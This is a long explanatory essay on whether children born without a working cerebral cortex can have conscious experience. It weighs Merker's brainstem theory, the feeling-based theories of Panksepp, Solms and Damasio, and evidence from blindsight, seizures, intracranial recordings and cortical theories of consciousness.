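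Merker concludes that scientists will overestimate what the cortex does if they credit it with every ability that disappears when it is damaged. His conclusion is well supported, and it strengthens his explanation of why adults with massive cortical damage can seem unaware when some of the children don't. The cats recovered only limited vision, though. They could turn towards moving things and approach them but couldn't tell patterns apart. The psychiatrist Ralf-Peter Behrendt objects in his commentary that turning towards an object may not involve seeing it consciously. The cats also had plenty of cortex left, so even if their recovered vision was conscious, it may have depended on the cortex as well as the colliculus.

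### Does the colliculus affect what people experience?

Merker predicts that in healthy people, one conscious content never replaces another without involving the midbrain system centred on the colliculus, even when the eyes stay still. He says a brain-imaging study by Watkins and colleagues (2006) confirmed this in one instance. Volunteers saw flashes and heard sounds while looking at a fixed point. The sounds created a visual illusion on some trials but not on others, even though the flashes and sounds were identical. The colliculus was more active when people experienced the illusion.

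This result fits the prediction but is weak support for the theory. Watkins and colleagues also found more activity in the primary visual cortex when people experienced the illusion, which a cortical theory would predict. A scan can't show whether the colliculus helped cause the experience or merely received the result from the cortex. Because every volunteer had a cortex, the study couldn't test whether a brainstem alone can support experience.

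Better evidence that the colliculus helps to choose targets comes from two monkey experiments that the neuroscientist Richard Krauzlis describes in his commentary. In one, experimenters temporarily switched off the part of the colliculus that represented a target, and the monkeys often looked at the wrong object. In the other, Krauzlis and a colleague stimulated the colliculus too weakly to move the eyes. Each target started on one side and moved toward the other, so they could tell whether stimulation affected the choice of object or the direction of the eye movement. The stimulation changed which object the monkey followed.

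Krauzlis still doubts that this supports a theory of consciousness. The colliculus may get its preferences from the cortex, and attending to something isn't the same as being aware of it. He suggests switching off neurons in the colliculus to see whether this impairs attention, before trying the harder test on awareness.

Daniel Collerton and Elaine Perry raise a more basic difficulty, which is that damage to the colliculus generally impairs orienting without abolishing consciousness. Merker expects this, because he thinks the brain has other ways to choose a target. Monkeys with collicular damage can still look at objects, but they make fewer kinds of eye movement and are hard to distract. His answer protects the theory, but if an animal stays conscious without a colliculus, then the colliculus isn't essential to consciousness, at least when there is a cortex to take over. Nobody knows what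 the same damage would do to a child without a cortex.

### Theories that start from feeling

Panksepp, Solms and the neurologist Antonio Damasio also think that the brainstem is fundamental to experience. But they think a creature's most basic experience is a feeling of how things are going for it, such as comfort, fear or pain, whereas Merker treats feelings as one of three factors in choosing an action.

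Panksepp's theory has the most detailed account of emotion. Solms and Panksepp list seven basic emotional systems, which Panksepp wrote in capitals to distinguish them from the everyday words: SEEKING, LUST, CARE, PLAY, RAGE, FEAR and PANIC/GRIEF. The evidence comes largely from stimulating deep parts of the brain in animals. The animals try to repeat stimulation at some sites and avoid it at others. Learning and thought build on these raw emotions and can restrain them. A child with hydranencephaly might have the raw emotions but much less learning and thought.

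Solms and Panksepp's paper differs from Merker in treating awareness of one's surroundings as a "higher cognitive function". Merker's simplest conscious creature already experiences a body in a world, whereas theirs may feel happy with no sense of what made it happy. If they are right, the girl on the mat might feel a burst of pleasure without experiencing it as coming from her left or from anyone. Their "upper brainstem" also extends higher than Merker's, up to the septal area, a small region deep in the front of the brain, so their theory applies less certainly to a child who has lost that region.

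The brainstem keeps track of the heart, gut, temperature and chemical balance, and Damasio thinks that basic feelings arise from this running map of the body's condition. He and a colleague have written that the behaviour of decorticate mammals is "consistent with feelings and consciousness". Damasio's theory fits a child who is soothed by warmth more directly than Panksepp's does. Panksepp explains emotions mainly by inherited systems for action, such as fighting or playing, which more directly fits a child who laughs at a game.

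Solms proposes a more general principle in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, treating feeling as an extension of homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its temperature, water and other conditions within safe limits. In his account, a fall in expected uncertainty feels pleasant and a rise feels unpleasant. One standard measure of uncertainty is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each outcome. If a hungry girl has a 50% chance of a meal, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If she hears someone preparing her food and the chance rises to 90%, the uncertainty drops to about 0.47 bits.

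But the uncertainty would also drop to 0.47 bits if the chance of a meal fell to 10%, and that would not please her, so Solms can't be relying on this measure alone. Since he builds on homeostasis, what matters is presumably how likely the body is to stay in the states it needs. On that reading, near-certain hunger is bad because it takes the body further from those states.

Solms's main evidence for the brainstem's role is that very small injuries there can cause coma. The smallest injuries known to do this are in or near the parabrachial nuclei, clusters of cells in the pons, the part of the brainstem just below the midbrain. Animals whose cortex has been removed, by contrast, stay awake and active. Solms concludes that the brainstem, unlike the cortex, passes a basic test for where a function is located.

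The test shows that people need part of the brainstem to be conscious. It doesn't show that the brainstem produces the experience, because a structure can be necessary for experience without producing it. The neuroscientist Christof Koch describes the deep brainstem nuclei as "enablers" of consciousness that supply no content. The crucial spot also lies below the structures in Merker's selection triangle, which fits poorly with his theory. Both theories could be partly right if the pons keeps the system running and the midbrain does the integrating.

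Evidence from pain gives the feeling-based theories some independent support. In his commentary on Merker, the pain researcher Marshall Devor notes that electrical stimulation of the cortex almost never hurts, while stimulation of parts of the thalamus and brainstem readily causes pain. Epileptic seizures are rarely painful, even when they spread widely, and large cortical injuries don't abolish pain. A possible exception is a report of pain from electrodes in the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, but Devor suspects that the current reached nearby membranes and blood vessels.

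This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks a single area of cortex produces pain. It is weaker evidence that the brainstem feels pain by itself, because Devor also notes that stimulating sites as low as the spinal cord can cause pain. Hardly anyone thinks the spinal cord feels that pain. It passes signals upwards, and the brainstem could be doing the same in a person with a cortex.

### Objections from prefrontal control, missing detail and dreams

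Some commentators think Merker is wrong about which structure is in control. Francisco Barceló and Robert Knight argue that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, can control the midbrain through direct fibres to the colliculus. In their earlier research, patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex on one side looked for upside-down triangles among upright ones. Unexpected images sometimes appeared, and in one condition these predicted that a target was coming. The patients learned to use this clue only when the images appeared on their good side. Their brains' usual electrical response to something new was also much weaker over both hemispheres.

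Merker distinguishes between being higher in sophistication and being higher in control. The prefrontal cortex can hold back an impulse, but strong pain, hunger or fear sometimes overrides this restraint. He would treat the prefrontal fibres as one more influence on a decision that the midbrain completes. The experiment shows that people need the prefrontal cortex to use some clues about what will happen next. That is a reason to expect a child without one to be worse at anticipating events, but it doesn't show whether she enjoys them when they happen.

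Francisco Aboitiz and colleagues question what a midbrain experience could contain. Neurons in the colliculus respond to things that move, appear or disappear, but they are fairly insensitive to what those things are. The commentators find it hard to imagine a conscious process without identifiable objects. They accept that the midbrain can support a brief, primitive kind of consciousness, but think the forebrain has to sustain it and fill in the objects. Sam Doesburg and Lawrence Ward similarly argue that only the cortex represents colour, form and motion in enough detail to account for ordinary human vision.

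Both objections do more to limit what the children could experience than to rule out experience. Merker accepts that the first midbrain "world" was probably little more than a map of directions with moving spots. A person woken by a loud bang may be startled before working out what it was, and that seems to be an experience, even if it has little detail. Merker's theory can therefore explain a child's pleasure at something nearby more easily than her pleasure at seeing and recognizing her mother.

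Behrendt's objection is based on dreams and hallucinations, which are vivid experiences that don't come from the outside world or guide what people do. Activity in the thalamus and cortex looks much the same in dreams as in waking life. Merker's prediction requires the superior colliculus to follow each change in a dream, which Behrendt doubts. He mentions a study in which the inferior colliculus was active during auditory hallucinations, but that is a different structure, and its activity doesn't show that it produced the voices.

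If researchers could show that dream scenes change without the midbrain system's involvement, Merker's account of ordinary human consciousness would be wrong. That finding would not rule out the more modest claim that a brainstem without a cortex can support simple feelings. Dreams are good evidence that a cortex can supply rich experience with very little help from the senses. They don't show how much a brain could feel without a cortex, and even during dreams the brainstem keeps the cortex active.

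### Why would any of this be felt?

The psychologist Allen Gardner, who admires Merker's article, mentions that he owns a robot vacuum cleaner. It backs away from obstacles, spends longer on dirty areas and looks for its charger when the battery runs low. It matches needs, targets and actions, but few people think it feels anything. Merker could reply that the robot has no model of its own body in a stable world. But many newer machines map a room and track their position in it, so he would have to either accept that they might feel something or identify what else feeling requires.

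Merker's theory gives a good reason for hunger and pain to influence the same decision, and it explains why a need becomes harder to ignore when only action will meet it. But a number representing the strength of the hunger or pain could have the same effects. The theory doesn't explain why pain hurts, unless one already accepts that being at the centre of such a model is the same as having experience.

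Panksepp's approach has a similar gap. He and Solms assume that rewarding and punishing brain states are felt, so observing that an animal works to repeat a stimulation can't test that assumption. Damasio has to explain why we feel only some of the body's condition, since the brainstem monitors blood pressure all day and we rarely notice it.

The philosopher David Chalmers calls the question of why brain processing is accompanied by experience the "hard problem". In *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, Solms argues that Chalmers chose the wrong examples, because people can see and remember things unconsciously but can't have a feeling they don't feel. That is true of the word "feeling", but it doesn't show that what the brainstem does is a feeling in that sense. Solms also thinks that brain activity and experience are two appearances of one underlying process,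 as lightning and thunder are of one electrical discharge, rather than cause and effect. He still needs to explain which bodily processes also appear as experience.

He suggests that feeling arises in situations the creature hasn't predicted. This is close to Merker's example of suffocation, where a need becomes conscious once automatic control fails. The idea is useful because it predicts when healthy people should and shouldn't report a feeling, but it doesn't explain why dealing with the unexpected should feel like anything. Theories that place consciousness in the cortex don't explain why cortical activity should feel like anything either, so this gap is no reason to prefer the cortex to the brainstem.

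## Could the children respond as they do without feeling anything?

The upper brainstem may well be able to turn a girl's head towards her father and make her smile. It might also do this without producing any feeling. People who think the children do feel something usually rely on an argument like this:

1. Some children with little or no working cortex smile, laugh and cry at what happens around them.
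2. When other people do this, they usually feel pleasure or distress.
3. The children would be unlikely to respond in these ways if they felt nothing.
4. The children therefore probably feel pleasure and distress.

Few people reject premise 2, and there is reasonable evidence for premise 1 in at least a few children, although there are doubts about how much cortex they have left. Most of the disagreement is about premise 3. Everyday experience can't settle it, because other people have a working cortex whenever they smile. If the brainstem produces the smile and the cortex produces the pleasure, the two will nearly always occur together in healthy people, but a child without a cortex will have only the smile.

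People can display an emotion without feeling it. After some brain injuries, people have fits of laughing or crying without feeling amused or sad. These fits often come at the wrong moment, though, whereas a child with hydranencephaly may laugh more and more as a game builds up. That makes the child's laughter look less like a malfunction, but it could still be an automatic response to the right trigger.

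### Piccinini's distinction and the grandmother's reply

In *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?*, Piccinini calls the evidence that the children are creature conscious "overwhelming", since they sleep and wake, respond appropriately to some things, and express emotions and preferences. He leaves open whether they are phenomenally conscious, because they can't describe what they feel.

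Piccinini (2007), in *The ontology of creature consciousness*, separates claims that are easy to confuse. Almost everyone agrees that people need a brainstem to be creature conscious. Merker adds that the brainstem can sustain creature consciousness by itself and that experience can take place there. Piccinini objects that Merker offers little support for the claim about experience beyond his support for the claim about creature consciousness. That support would be enough if creature consciousness always brought experience with it, but Piccinini finds this hard to believe because people perceive and think a good deal unconsciously. He suggests instead that creature consciousness is part of what makes experience possible. If so, the children meet one condition for experience, but nobody knows whether there are others or what they might be.

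Piccinini published the letter from the grandmother who accused him of ignoring reality. She wrote that her granddaughter had no cortical tissue and a poorly working midbrain, yet learned to say two words, to colour and to communicate, and showed love. She called such children's responses "absolute proof" of voluntary control and asked how emotion could exist without consciousness.

If her description is accurate, it is a problem for Merker as well as for his critics, because his theory relies on a working midbrain. The letter doesn't say how doctors had assessed the girl's brain. Her question about emotion is also ambiguous. If "emotion" means a feeling, it requires consciousness, but a critic will doubt that the girl had feelings. If it means behaviour such as smiling and crying, a critic will say it can exist without consciousness.

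A reader of the letter pointed out that a brain might use information to control action without any experience. In that case, the reader wrote, the girl's voluntary control wouldn't prove that she had experiences and might not even be evidence that she did. The reader is right that it wouldn't be proof, but the claim that it might not be evidence needs more argument, because behaviour is evidence of feeling as long as it is more likely with feeling than without it.

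### The sleep test

Piccinini proposed a test that doesn't require the children to speak. In rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, a person's eyes dart about, most muscles go limp and vivid dreams are common. Piccinini counts people as creature conscious both when they are awake and when they are in REM sleep. He suggested that if the children's sleep has phases that differ as REM and non-REM sleep do, this would be evidence that they are phenomenally conscious.

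The mother of an eight-year-old girl with hydranencephaly wrote to him that she often saw rapid eye movements while her daughter slept. He replied in his post that, if she was right, the burden of proof would start to shift to people who deny that the children have experiences, and he called for neuroscientists to investigate. A reader, Nigel Pedersen, answered that doctors identify REM sleep by the EEG and limp muscles as well as eye movements, and that the girl's EEG was likely to be very abnormal. He also doubted that REM-like sleep would show that she had experiences.

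His doubt seems justified. The pons generates the eye movements and the limpness, and cats keep both after the brainstem is cut above the pons. A child with a healthy brainstem should therefore have something like REM sleep whether or not she feels anything. Scientists associate REM sleep with dreaming only because people who wake from it can describe their dreams, and people who wake from other phases often describe dreams too. A night in a sleep laboratory could confirm what the mother saw, but it would provide little evidence about whether her daughter dreams.

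### Blindsight

The classic example of responding without experience is blindsight, which follows damage to the visual cortex. In one kind of test, an experimenter flashes an X or an O in the part of the visual field where a patient says he sees nothing. When asked to guess the letter, he does far better than chance. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, puts accuracy as high as 90% in some tasks.

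Similar cases exist for hearing and smell. Scientific American's *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?* suggests that the children may be like these patients, with activity below the cortex producing their reactions but no experience. The article draws on the philosopher Matthias Michel, who says unconscious processes drive most of what people do. He thinks even seeing a dim light requires something like a cortex.

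Michel developed the argument in a 2026 paper. *Consciousness doesn't do that* (Grilo, 2026) contains an AI-written summary of the paper, which Michel approved. Michel argues that people overestimate what consciousness does because they notice only their conscious states. When a car rushes towards you, an unconscious system for detecting threats may make you freeze, even though fear seems to be the cause. By the same reasoning, something other than pleasure may cause a smile, so a child might smile without feeling pleasure.

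He also collects cases of learning that seem to involve no awareness. Rats whose spinal cords have been cut off from their brains can learn from the consequences of their movements, and so can headless cockroaches. Animals under anaesthesia can even learn to connect two events separated by a gap in time. These results weaken the evidence from learning in hydranencephaly, because if an isolated spinal cord can learn that a movement has an effect, a child who learns to kick a rattling toy needn't feel anything either.

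Other experiments seemed to show that some kinds of learning do require awareness. Michel replies that the experimenters typically kept people unaware of a picture or sound by making it so faint or brief that their brains could barely use it, so they were in effect comparing good perception with almost none. Schwitzgebel objects that being able to tell things apart may be a component of consciousness, much as being energetic is a component of extraversion. An experimenter who holds that ability constant might then remove part of the consciousness being studied. If Schwitzgebel is right, more abilities may depend on consciousness than Michel allows. Simple learning still wouldn't be a good sign of consciousness, unless one thinks that a rat's isolated spinal cord, which can also learn in simple ways, has experiences.

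### How far does the comparison with blindsight go?

Blindsight patients have lost only part of the cortex. Some visual signals reach the rest of it through the colliculus and thalamus, so the patients' correct guesses may depend on cortex that still works. Blindsight therefore shows that people can respond to things they say they don't see, but not that the brainstem produces the response. This limits how far a critic can use blindsight to argue that the children respond without feeling anything. Blindsight doesn't do much to support the view that they are conscious either, because if a response can be unconscious in someone with most of a cortex, it isn't obvious why it should be conscious in someone with none.

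Blindsight patients also usually respond only when an experimenter asks them to guess, while the children laugh and fuss without prompting. But in a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau mentions that people with blindsight spontaneously dodge obstacles. The patients also have a reason to hold back that the children don't have, since adults who believe they can't see something won't usually reach for it.

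Some researchers doubt that blindsight is unconscious. Merker relies on a patient, GY, who has featured in a disproportionate share of the research. For years GY said that he was aware of "something" in his blind area but that it wasn't like seeing. In 2001 Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth asked him to compare this awareness with artificial images shown in his good field, and he found a match that was clearly visual. Merker concludes that GY had visual experience all along and that verbal reports are a poor guide when an experience is faint or unfamiliar.

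That is a good reason not to treat GY as a clear case of unconscious vision, but a weaker reason to dismiss blindsight in general. Michel writes that another patient, DB, was sometimes more accurate where he reported no awareness than where he reported some. If his accuracy came from faint conscious vision, we would expect the opposite.

Solms, who holds that a feeling can't be unconscious, replies that vision was the wrong place to start. He has spent time with children who have hydranencephaly and says the evidence that they feel is "exactly the same" as for a dog or cat. But dogs and cats have a cortex, and Michel thinks this makes a dog's whimper better evidence of pain than the same sound from an animal without one. Whether that distinction is justified depends on whether a cortex is necessary for feeling, so the comparison with pets can't settle the matter for either side.

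### Behrendt on unconscious behaviour

In his commentary on Merker, Behrendt argues that purposeful behaviour is mainly instinctive and that even social behaviour is largely unconscious. In his view, consciousness becomes important when someone has to delay or change an impulse based on past experience, for example because two goals conflict. He thinks the simplest explanation of the children's signs of pleasure is that the right stimulus sets off patterns of behaviour built into the upper brainstem.

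A startle or a single smile is easiest to explain without feeling. It is harder to explain why a child smiles at her mother's voice but goes still for a stranger's, because the response depends on what she has learned about particular people. Unconscious learning could still explain this by changing what triggers her responses. But an explanation that can add a new trigger for each new observation isn't obviously simpler than saying the child likes her mother.

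Behrendt also asks why Merker regards the children as conscious but not a jellyfish, which also responds purposefully. Merker answers that responsiveness never entails consciousness, since plants respond to light and thermostats respond to cold. He says consciousness depends on whether the creature has a working neural mechanism for it, and he thinks the children have one in the upper brainstem while the jellyfish doesn't.

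The answer is consistent, but it means Merker can't use the children's smiles as independent proof of his theory. If behaviour counts as evidence of experience only in a creature with the right mechanism, he has to show that the upper brainstem is such a mechanism before he can rely on the smiles. Behrendt has a similar difficulty, because he needs a reason other than the missing cortex to treat these smiles as automatic when he wouldn't say the same of another child's.

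### What returns after an absence seizure?

Merker told Behrendt that he considers the children's absence seizures, not their signs of pleasure, the "weighty" observation. In the 2014 survey by Aleman and Merker, 60% of 101 caregivers said that the child had blank, unresponsive spells lasting from seconds to minutes. Of 61 who answered a further question, 53 found it easy to tell when the child was "back". The child would blink, look around, start playing again or laugh. Aleman and Merker argue that the child isn't asleep during a spell, so what she returns to afterwards "can only be consciousness".

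Some of these spells may not have been absence seizures, which often last only a few seconds. One caregiver said the child's lips returned to their normal colour afterwards, which suggests a different kind of seizure. Aleman and Merker acknowledge that nobody had yet studied these absences physiologically in hydranencephaly.

Even if every spell was an absence seizure, the argument is circular. Doctors can call such a seizure a lapse of consciousness in an adult because he can tell them that he is conscious the rest of the time. In these children, observers see only that responses stop and then start again. That is a return to consciousness only if the child was conscious when she was responding, which is the point in dispute. A computer that freezes and recovers also starts responding again, but few people would say it had regained consciousness.

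A child who stops responding during a spell might still feel something but be unable to show it. An adult who remembers nothing of a spell may have had experiences that left no memory.

The critic can even use absence seizures as an argument. Merker notes that during a seizure, patients sometimes carry on with what they were doing and may even speak automatically. If they are unconscious, as he assumes, then people can do fairly complicated things without experience. That makes it harder to say that any particular action is too complicated to be unconscious, although these patients have a cortex, so their behaviour doesn't show what a brainstem can do unconsciously.

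The spells are still useful evidence about creature consciousness. They suggest that a child's normal state involves more than having her eyes open, because she can lose something while staying awake. This counts against calling that state vegetative. To treat the spells as evidence of experience, researchers would need to show that these seizures disrupt activity that people need for experience, and that the activity doesn't come from the cortex.

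### An illustration with invented numbers

The dispute about premise 3 is over how likely the children's behaviour would be if they felt nothing. A simple calculation shows how much this likelihood matters. Let *p* be someone's confidence, before seeing the behaviour, that a child has experiences. Let *a* be the chance of the behaviour if she does and *b* the chance if she doesn't. After seeing the behaviour, the person's confidence should be *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*). The numbers in the table are invented.

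| Chance of the behaviour with experience (*a*) | Chance without experience (*b*) | New confidence, starting at 50% | New confidence, starting at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 32% |
| 90% | 60% | 60% | 7% |

Someone who starts undecided, at 50%, and thinks the behaviour would be rare without experience ends up 90% confident that the children have experiences. Someone who also starts at 50% but agrees with Behrendt that the brainstem could easily produce the behaviour unconsciously rises only to 60%, even if the two agree about how the children behave. The last column is for a person who was already fairly sure that experience needs a cortex.

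Once a child has been seen to smile, crying and laughing may add much less evidence of experience, because a brainstem that can produce an unfelt smile can probably produce unfelt crying and laughter too. If the three behaviours were independent evidence, each nine times as likely with experience as without it, someone who started undecided would end up about 99.9% confident that the child has experiences (odds of 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1). Since they probably aren't independent, together they justify less confidence than that.

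A reader of Grilo's post suggested that Michel's argument is stronger against the claim that an ability requires consciousness than against the claim that the ability is some evidence of it, and Grilo agreed. In terms of the calculation, blindsight shows that *b* isn't zero for some responses, but not that it is as high as *a* for a child who laughs at a familiar game.

### Which behaviours would be the best evidence?

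Startling at a noise is very weak evidence of consciousness, because it is about as likely without conscious experience as with it. Simple learning isn't much better evidence, because a spinal cord can also learn in simple ways. Telling a mother's voice from a stranger's is somewhat stronger evidence, especially if the child's response changes with the situation.

Michel identifies two abilities that may be more closely linked to consciousness. One is judging how likely you are to be right. Experimenters adjusted a task so that GY did equally well in his good and blind fields, then let him bet on his answers. His bets matched his accuracy less closely in the blind field. The other ability is overriding an automatic response to follow a new rule. When GY had to say where a stimulus had *not* appeared, he did worse than chance in his blind field, and worse still when the stimulus was stronger,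 apparently because he couldn't stop himself from naming the place where it was.

Someone could adapt the second task for a child who hears well and can turn her head. A click would come from one side, and her mother's voice would follow from the other. She would automatically turn towards the click, so she would have to learn to turn away from it to face her mother. If she managed this, and did better with louder clicks, she would be doing something that GY couldn't do in his blind field. The experimenters would then need to change the rule, because with enough repetition turning away could become automatic too.

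A betting test would be harder because the child would have to use switches. She might press one of two switches to identify a voice, or a third to skip the trial, and experimenters could check whether she skipped mostly when she would have been wrong. In the 2014 survey, only 31% of 88 caregivers said that their child could work switches on purpose.

A child who failed these tests might still feel pain or pleasure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20% of children who have experiences would pass, and 2% of those who don't. If we began 50% confident that a child has experiences, a pass would raise our confidence to 91%, but a failure would lower it only to 45%. Also, much of the evidence that these abilities depend on consciousness comes from GY. If he had faint conscious vision, his results may show how people handle a weak experience rather than what they can't do without any.

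Experiments on people who can describe their feelings could help determine how much of the brainstem's activity is felt. *Transcranial Focused Ultrasound for Identifying the Neural Substrate of Conscious Perception* (Freeman, Odegaard and colleagues, 2025) discusses how to do this with ultrasound, which can reach deep parts of the brain from outside the skull. Michel co-wrote the paper, although he and Freeman disagree about where consciousness arises. He told Scientific American that he would be "blown away" if someone who had lost the sensation of pain through cortical damage regained it while researchers stimulated structures below the cortex. That person would still have the rest of their cortex, so the result wouldn't prove that a child without one can feel pain, but it would make her crying harder to dismiss as a reflex.

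## Do theories that place consciousness in the cortex survive these cases?

Michel and others who tie experience to the cortex question what the children's behaviour shows, but they also cite other evidence. In many experiments, the cortex responds differently when people notice something than when they miss it. Adults who lose most of the cortex also usually show no sign of awareness. Anyone who thinks a brainstem can support experience by itself has to account for both findings.

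### Recordings from inside the brain

The most precise evidence comes from people with severe epilepsy, whose doctors put electrodes inside the skull to find where the seizures start. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (Stockart, Robin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 articles based on such recordings. In a typical experiment, researchers repeatedly show a picture so faint that the patient sees it on some trials and misses it on others. Because the picture is the same each time, it can't explain why the brain responds differently when the patient sees it.

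In one study, flickering patterns hid a face that appeared in one of two intervals. Five patients chose which interval contained the face and rated how clearly they had seen it. Fast electrical activity in the fusiform gyrus, a region on the underside of the brain that responds strongly to faces, matched these ratings better than it matched the strength of the image.

The results of another study fit less well. Patients who had already seen a clear version of a picture were more likely to say that they could see a degraded version, but activity in this part of the cortex didn't increase. This part may only set up the conditions for experience, or the earlier viewing may have changed what the patients said without changing what they saw.

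Most of these experiments also fail to separate seeing something from preparing to report it. Stockart and several colleagues from the review tried to do so in 29 patients. Patients pressed a button whenever they saw a face, and the researchers trained a computer program to distinguish seen from unseen faces using the patients' brain activity. They then showed fainter and stronger faces without asking for any response. The program could still distinguish the fainter faces from the stronger ones using activity in the visual cortex on the underside of the brain, but not using frontal or parietal activity. This makes it unlikely that the visual activity was merely preparation for pressing a button, though the researchers had to assume that the patients saw the stronger faces more often.

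Activity in the cortex isn't enough for experience. Boly (2026) notes in *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand* that neurons fire intensely across wide areas during some seizures in which the person is unconscious. In deep sleep, sounds still produce a strong response in the auditory cortex, but Stockart and colleagues describe signs that feedback from other areas is weaker. If the cortex produces experience, it must do so through how its activity is organised.

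All the people in these studies had a brainstem as well as a cortex, and researchers have rarely recorded from the deeper structures. When one team recorded from the thalamus in five patients, the thalamus responded differently to seen and unseen images within about 200 milliseconds. Signals then seemed to flow from the thalamus to the prefrontal cortex rather than the reverse. Stockart and colleagues acknowledge a "cortico-centric bias" in the field and stress that even the best correlates show only correlation. In *The complexity of the stream of consciousness*, a 2022 brain-scan study by Coppola and colleagues, activity in the cortex helped to predict how conscious people were even after allowing for other regions, but activity below the cortex was also a good predictor when considered alone.

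Methods may influence the conclusions too. Mudrik (2025) discusses evidence that a study's choice of methods predicts which theory it will support. The experiments are strong evidence that the cortex shapes what an ordinary adult sees and hears, but much weaker evidence about a child who never had a working cortex, because they compare one experience with another in people who are already conscious and can say what they saw.

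### Why do adults and children differ?

The adult cases seem more relevant because these patients have lost the cortex. If a brainstem is enough for experience, one might expect some of them to laugh at a familiar joke or turn to a relative's voice.

Coppola questions how clear these cases are. A standard medical textbook lists "diffuse, bilateral destruction" of the cortex as a cause of coma, but he finds that the reported cases mostly involve poisoning or a failure of the brain's metabolism, which can also damage deeper structures. Another textbook calls the lack of evidence that destroying only the cortex causes coma "surprising". In one study, injuries to the cortex were associated with loss of consciousness to the extent that the injured areas were connected to the brainstem.

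This weakens the argument from adults but doesn't remove the contrast with the children. Coppola gives no example of an adult who lost the whole cortex and still enjoys games, as some of the children seem to. The evidence lacks a case of an adult whose cortex is gone but whose brainstem is demonstrably healthy.

The contrast has at least three possible explanations. In their 1999 paper, Shewmon and colleagues suggested that the children's abilities may reflect "vertical" plasticity, in which lower structures take over some functions of a cortex lost early in development. Merker holds that the upper brainstem normally supports experience, so no takeover is needed. He thinks adults fare worse because losing the cortex also disrupts brainstem circuits that had long received signals from it. A defender of the cortical requirement can say that neither group feels anything, and that the children's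 brainstems produce livelier behaviour because they developed without a cortex to depend on.

Comparing children who lost the cortex at different ages wouldn't distinguish Shewmon's explanation from Merker's, because both predict that earlier loss does less harm. They differ over what an adult brainstem can do. If Merker is right, it already has the necessary circuits, which may only be suppressed, much as a cat's superior colliculus was until Sprague removed the source of inhibition. Reducing the inhibition in an adult with massive cortical damage might then restore some responses within hours or days. If Shewmon is right, the adult brainstem never acquired these functions, so reducing inhibition shouldn't help much.

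Anatomy could provide a second test. A takeover should leave traces, such as unusual connections in the midbrain or thalamus of a responsive child, whereas Merker would expect fairly ordinary wiring. But any brain that develops without a cortex will have some odd connections, so researchers would also have to show that the child uses them.

The animal evidence favours Merker on behaviour, since rats whose cortex is removed in adulthood have deficits similar to those of rats operated on as newborns. But the rats operated on as newborns do better at some things, and rats are an imperfect guide to people, so both explanations could be partly right.

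If either of them is right, not all human beings need a cortex to be conscious. If a child's brainstem has taken over producing experience, she has experience without a cortex, however unusual her development. An appeal to plasticity can defend only the narrower claim that people whose brains developed normally need a cortex.

### Global workspace theory

Theories of consciousness differ in the role they give the cortex, so these cases challenge some theories more than others. Most of the theories grew out of research on healthy adults, and the predictions below are inferences from their central claims.

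According to global neuronal workspace theory, many specialised systems in the brain work unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when a sudden surge of activity, called ignition, broadcasts it to all of them at once. Its supporters think that in humans, neurons in the prefrontal and parietal cortex, linked in loops with the thalamus, do most of this broadcasting.

Taken as a claim about human anatomy, the global neuronal workspace theory implies that most of these children have no experience. Some keep patches of frontal cortex, but parietal tissue rarely survives, and most of the connections between areas are missing. But two of the theory's main developers, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), don't treat anatomy as all that matters. Commenting on research into an AI model, they write that a machine can approximate the functional architecture of conscious processing, though they list its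 different anatomy among their reasons for caution. If a machine without neurons can come close to that architecture, it would be odd to rule out a midbrain just because it isn't cortex.

The question then is whether a brainstem can broadcast information. Merker's proposed hub collects signals from many regions, but it does so to select one action, which is less than making information available for any purpose. Better evidence would be a child using the same information in several ways. Suppose she learns that a certain tune means her father is about to come in. If she then looks at the door, stops fussing and presses a switch to call him, without separate training for each response, several of her brain's systems probably have access to what she learned.

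Nobody has tested a child in this way, so the best reply from supporters of the theory is that each response doctors and parents have described could come from a separate unconscious system, as in blindsight.

Evidence from people with a cortex also challenges the theory's anatomical claim. In a large study that included recordings from 34 patients, researchers could tell from activity at the back of the cortex what kind of picture a patient was looking at for as long as it stayed on the screen. They could do so only briefly from activity in the prefrontal cortex. The theory also predicts a burst of activity when a picture disappears, but Stockart and colleagues found only "anecdotal evidence" for this.

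### Recurrent processing theory

Signals from the eyes sweep forward through the visual cortex, from simpler to more complex areas. According to recurrent processing theory, this sweep is unconscious, and experience arises when later areas send signals back to earlier ones. The theory doesn't require a prefrontal cortex or the ability to report anything, so it is more compatible than workspace theory with consciousness in a child who can't speak.

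A theory that ties conscious hearing to feedback within the auditory cortex predicts that most of these children don't experience sound, because that part of the cortex rarely survives. Yet they respond most readily to sounds. A surviving patch of occipital cortex might still contain some feedback loops, but it may receive no signals from the eyes.

Supporters can reply that the children detect sounds with the brainstem without experiencing them. That is consistent, but it raises the question of why only feedback in the cortex should matter. Coppola thinks the brainstem is also well placed to form feedback loops. If feedback is enough wherever it occurs, the theory allows experience in the midbrain. If it isn't enough, supporters need to explain what the cortex adds. Pointing to healthy adults can't answer that alone, because their cortical feedback always occurs alongside everything else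 the cortex does.

### Higher-order theories

According to higher-order theories, a pain or a sight is conscious only if the brain also represents itself as being in that state. This second representation needn't be a deliberate thought such as "I am in pain". In some versions, it merely points to a signal elsewhere in the brain and marks that signal as something the person is perceiving. Supporters usually place the second representation in the prefrontal cortex.

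The best-documented difficulty for theories that place consciousness in the prefrontal cortex is Coppola's description of an eight-year-old born with almost no frontal lobes but most of the rest of the cortex. The child's attention and abstract thinking were impaired, but emotions, language and memory were relatively normal. Supporters can reply that other parts of the cortex had taken over. They can also cite evidence that briefly disrupting part of the prefrontal cortex with magnetic pulses made people worse at judging how well they had done on a visual task, but no worse at the task itself. This shows that the region helps people monitor their perceptions, but not that they stopped having those perceptions when the monitoring got worse.

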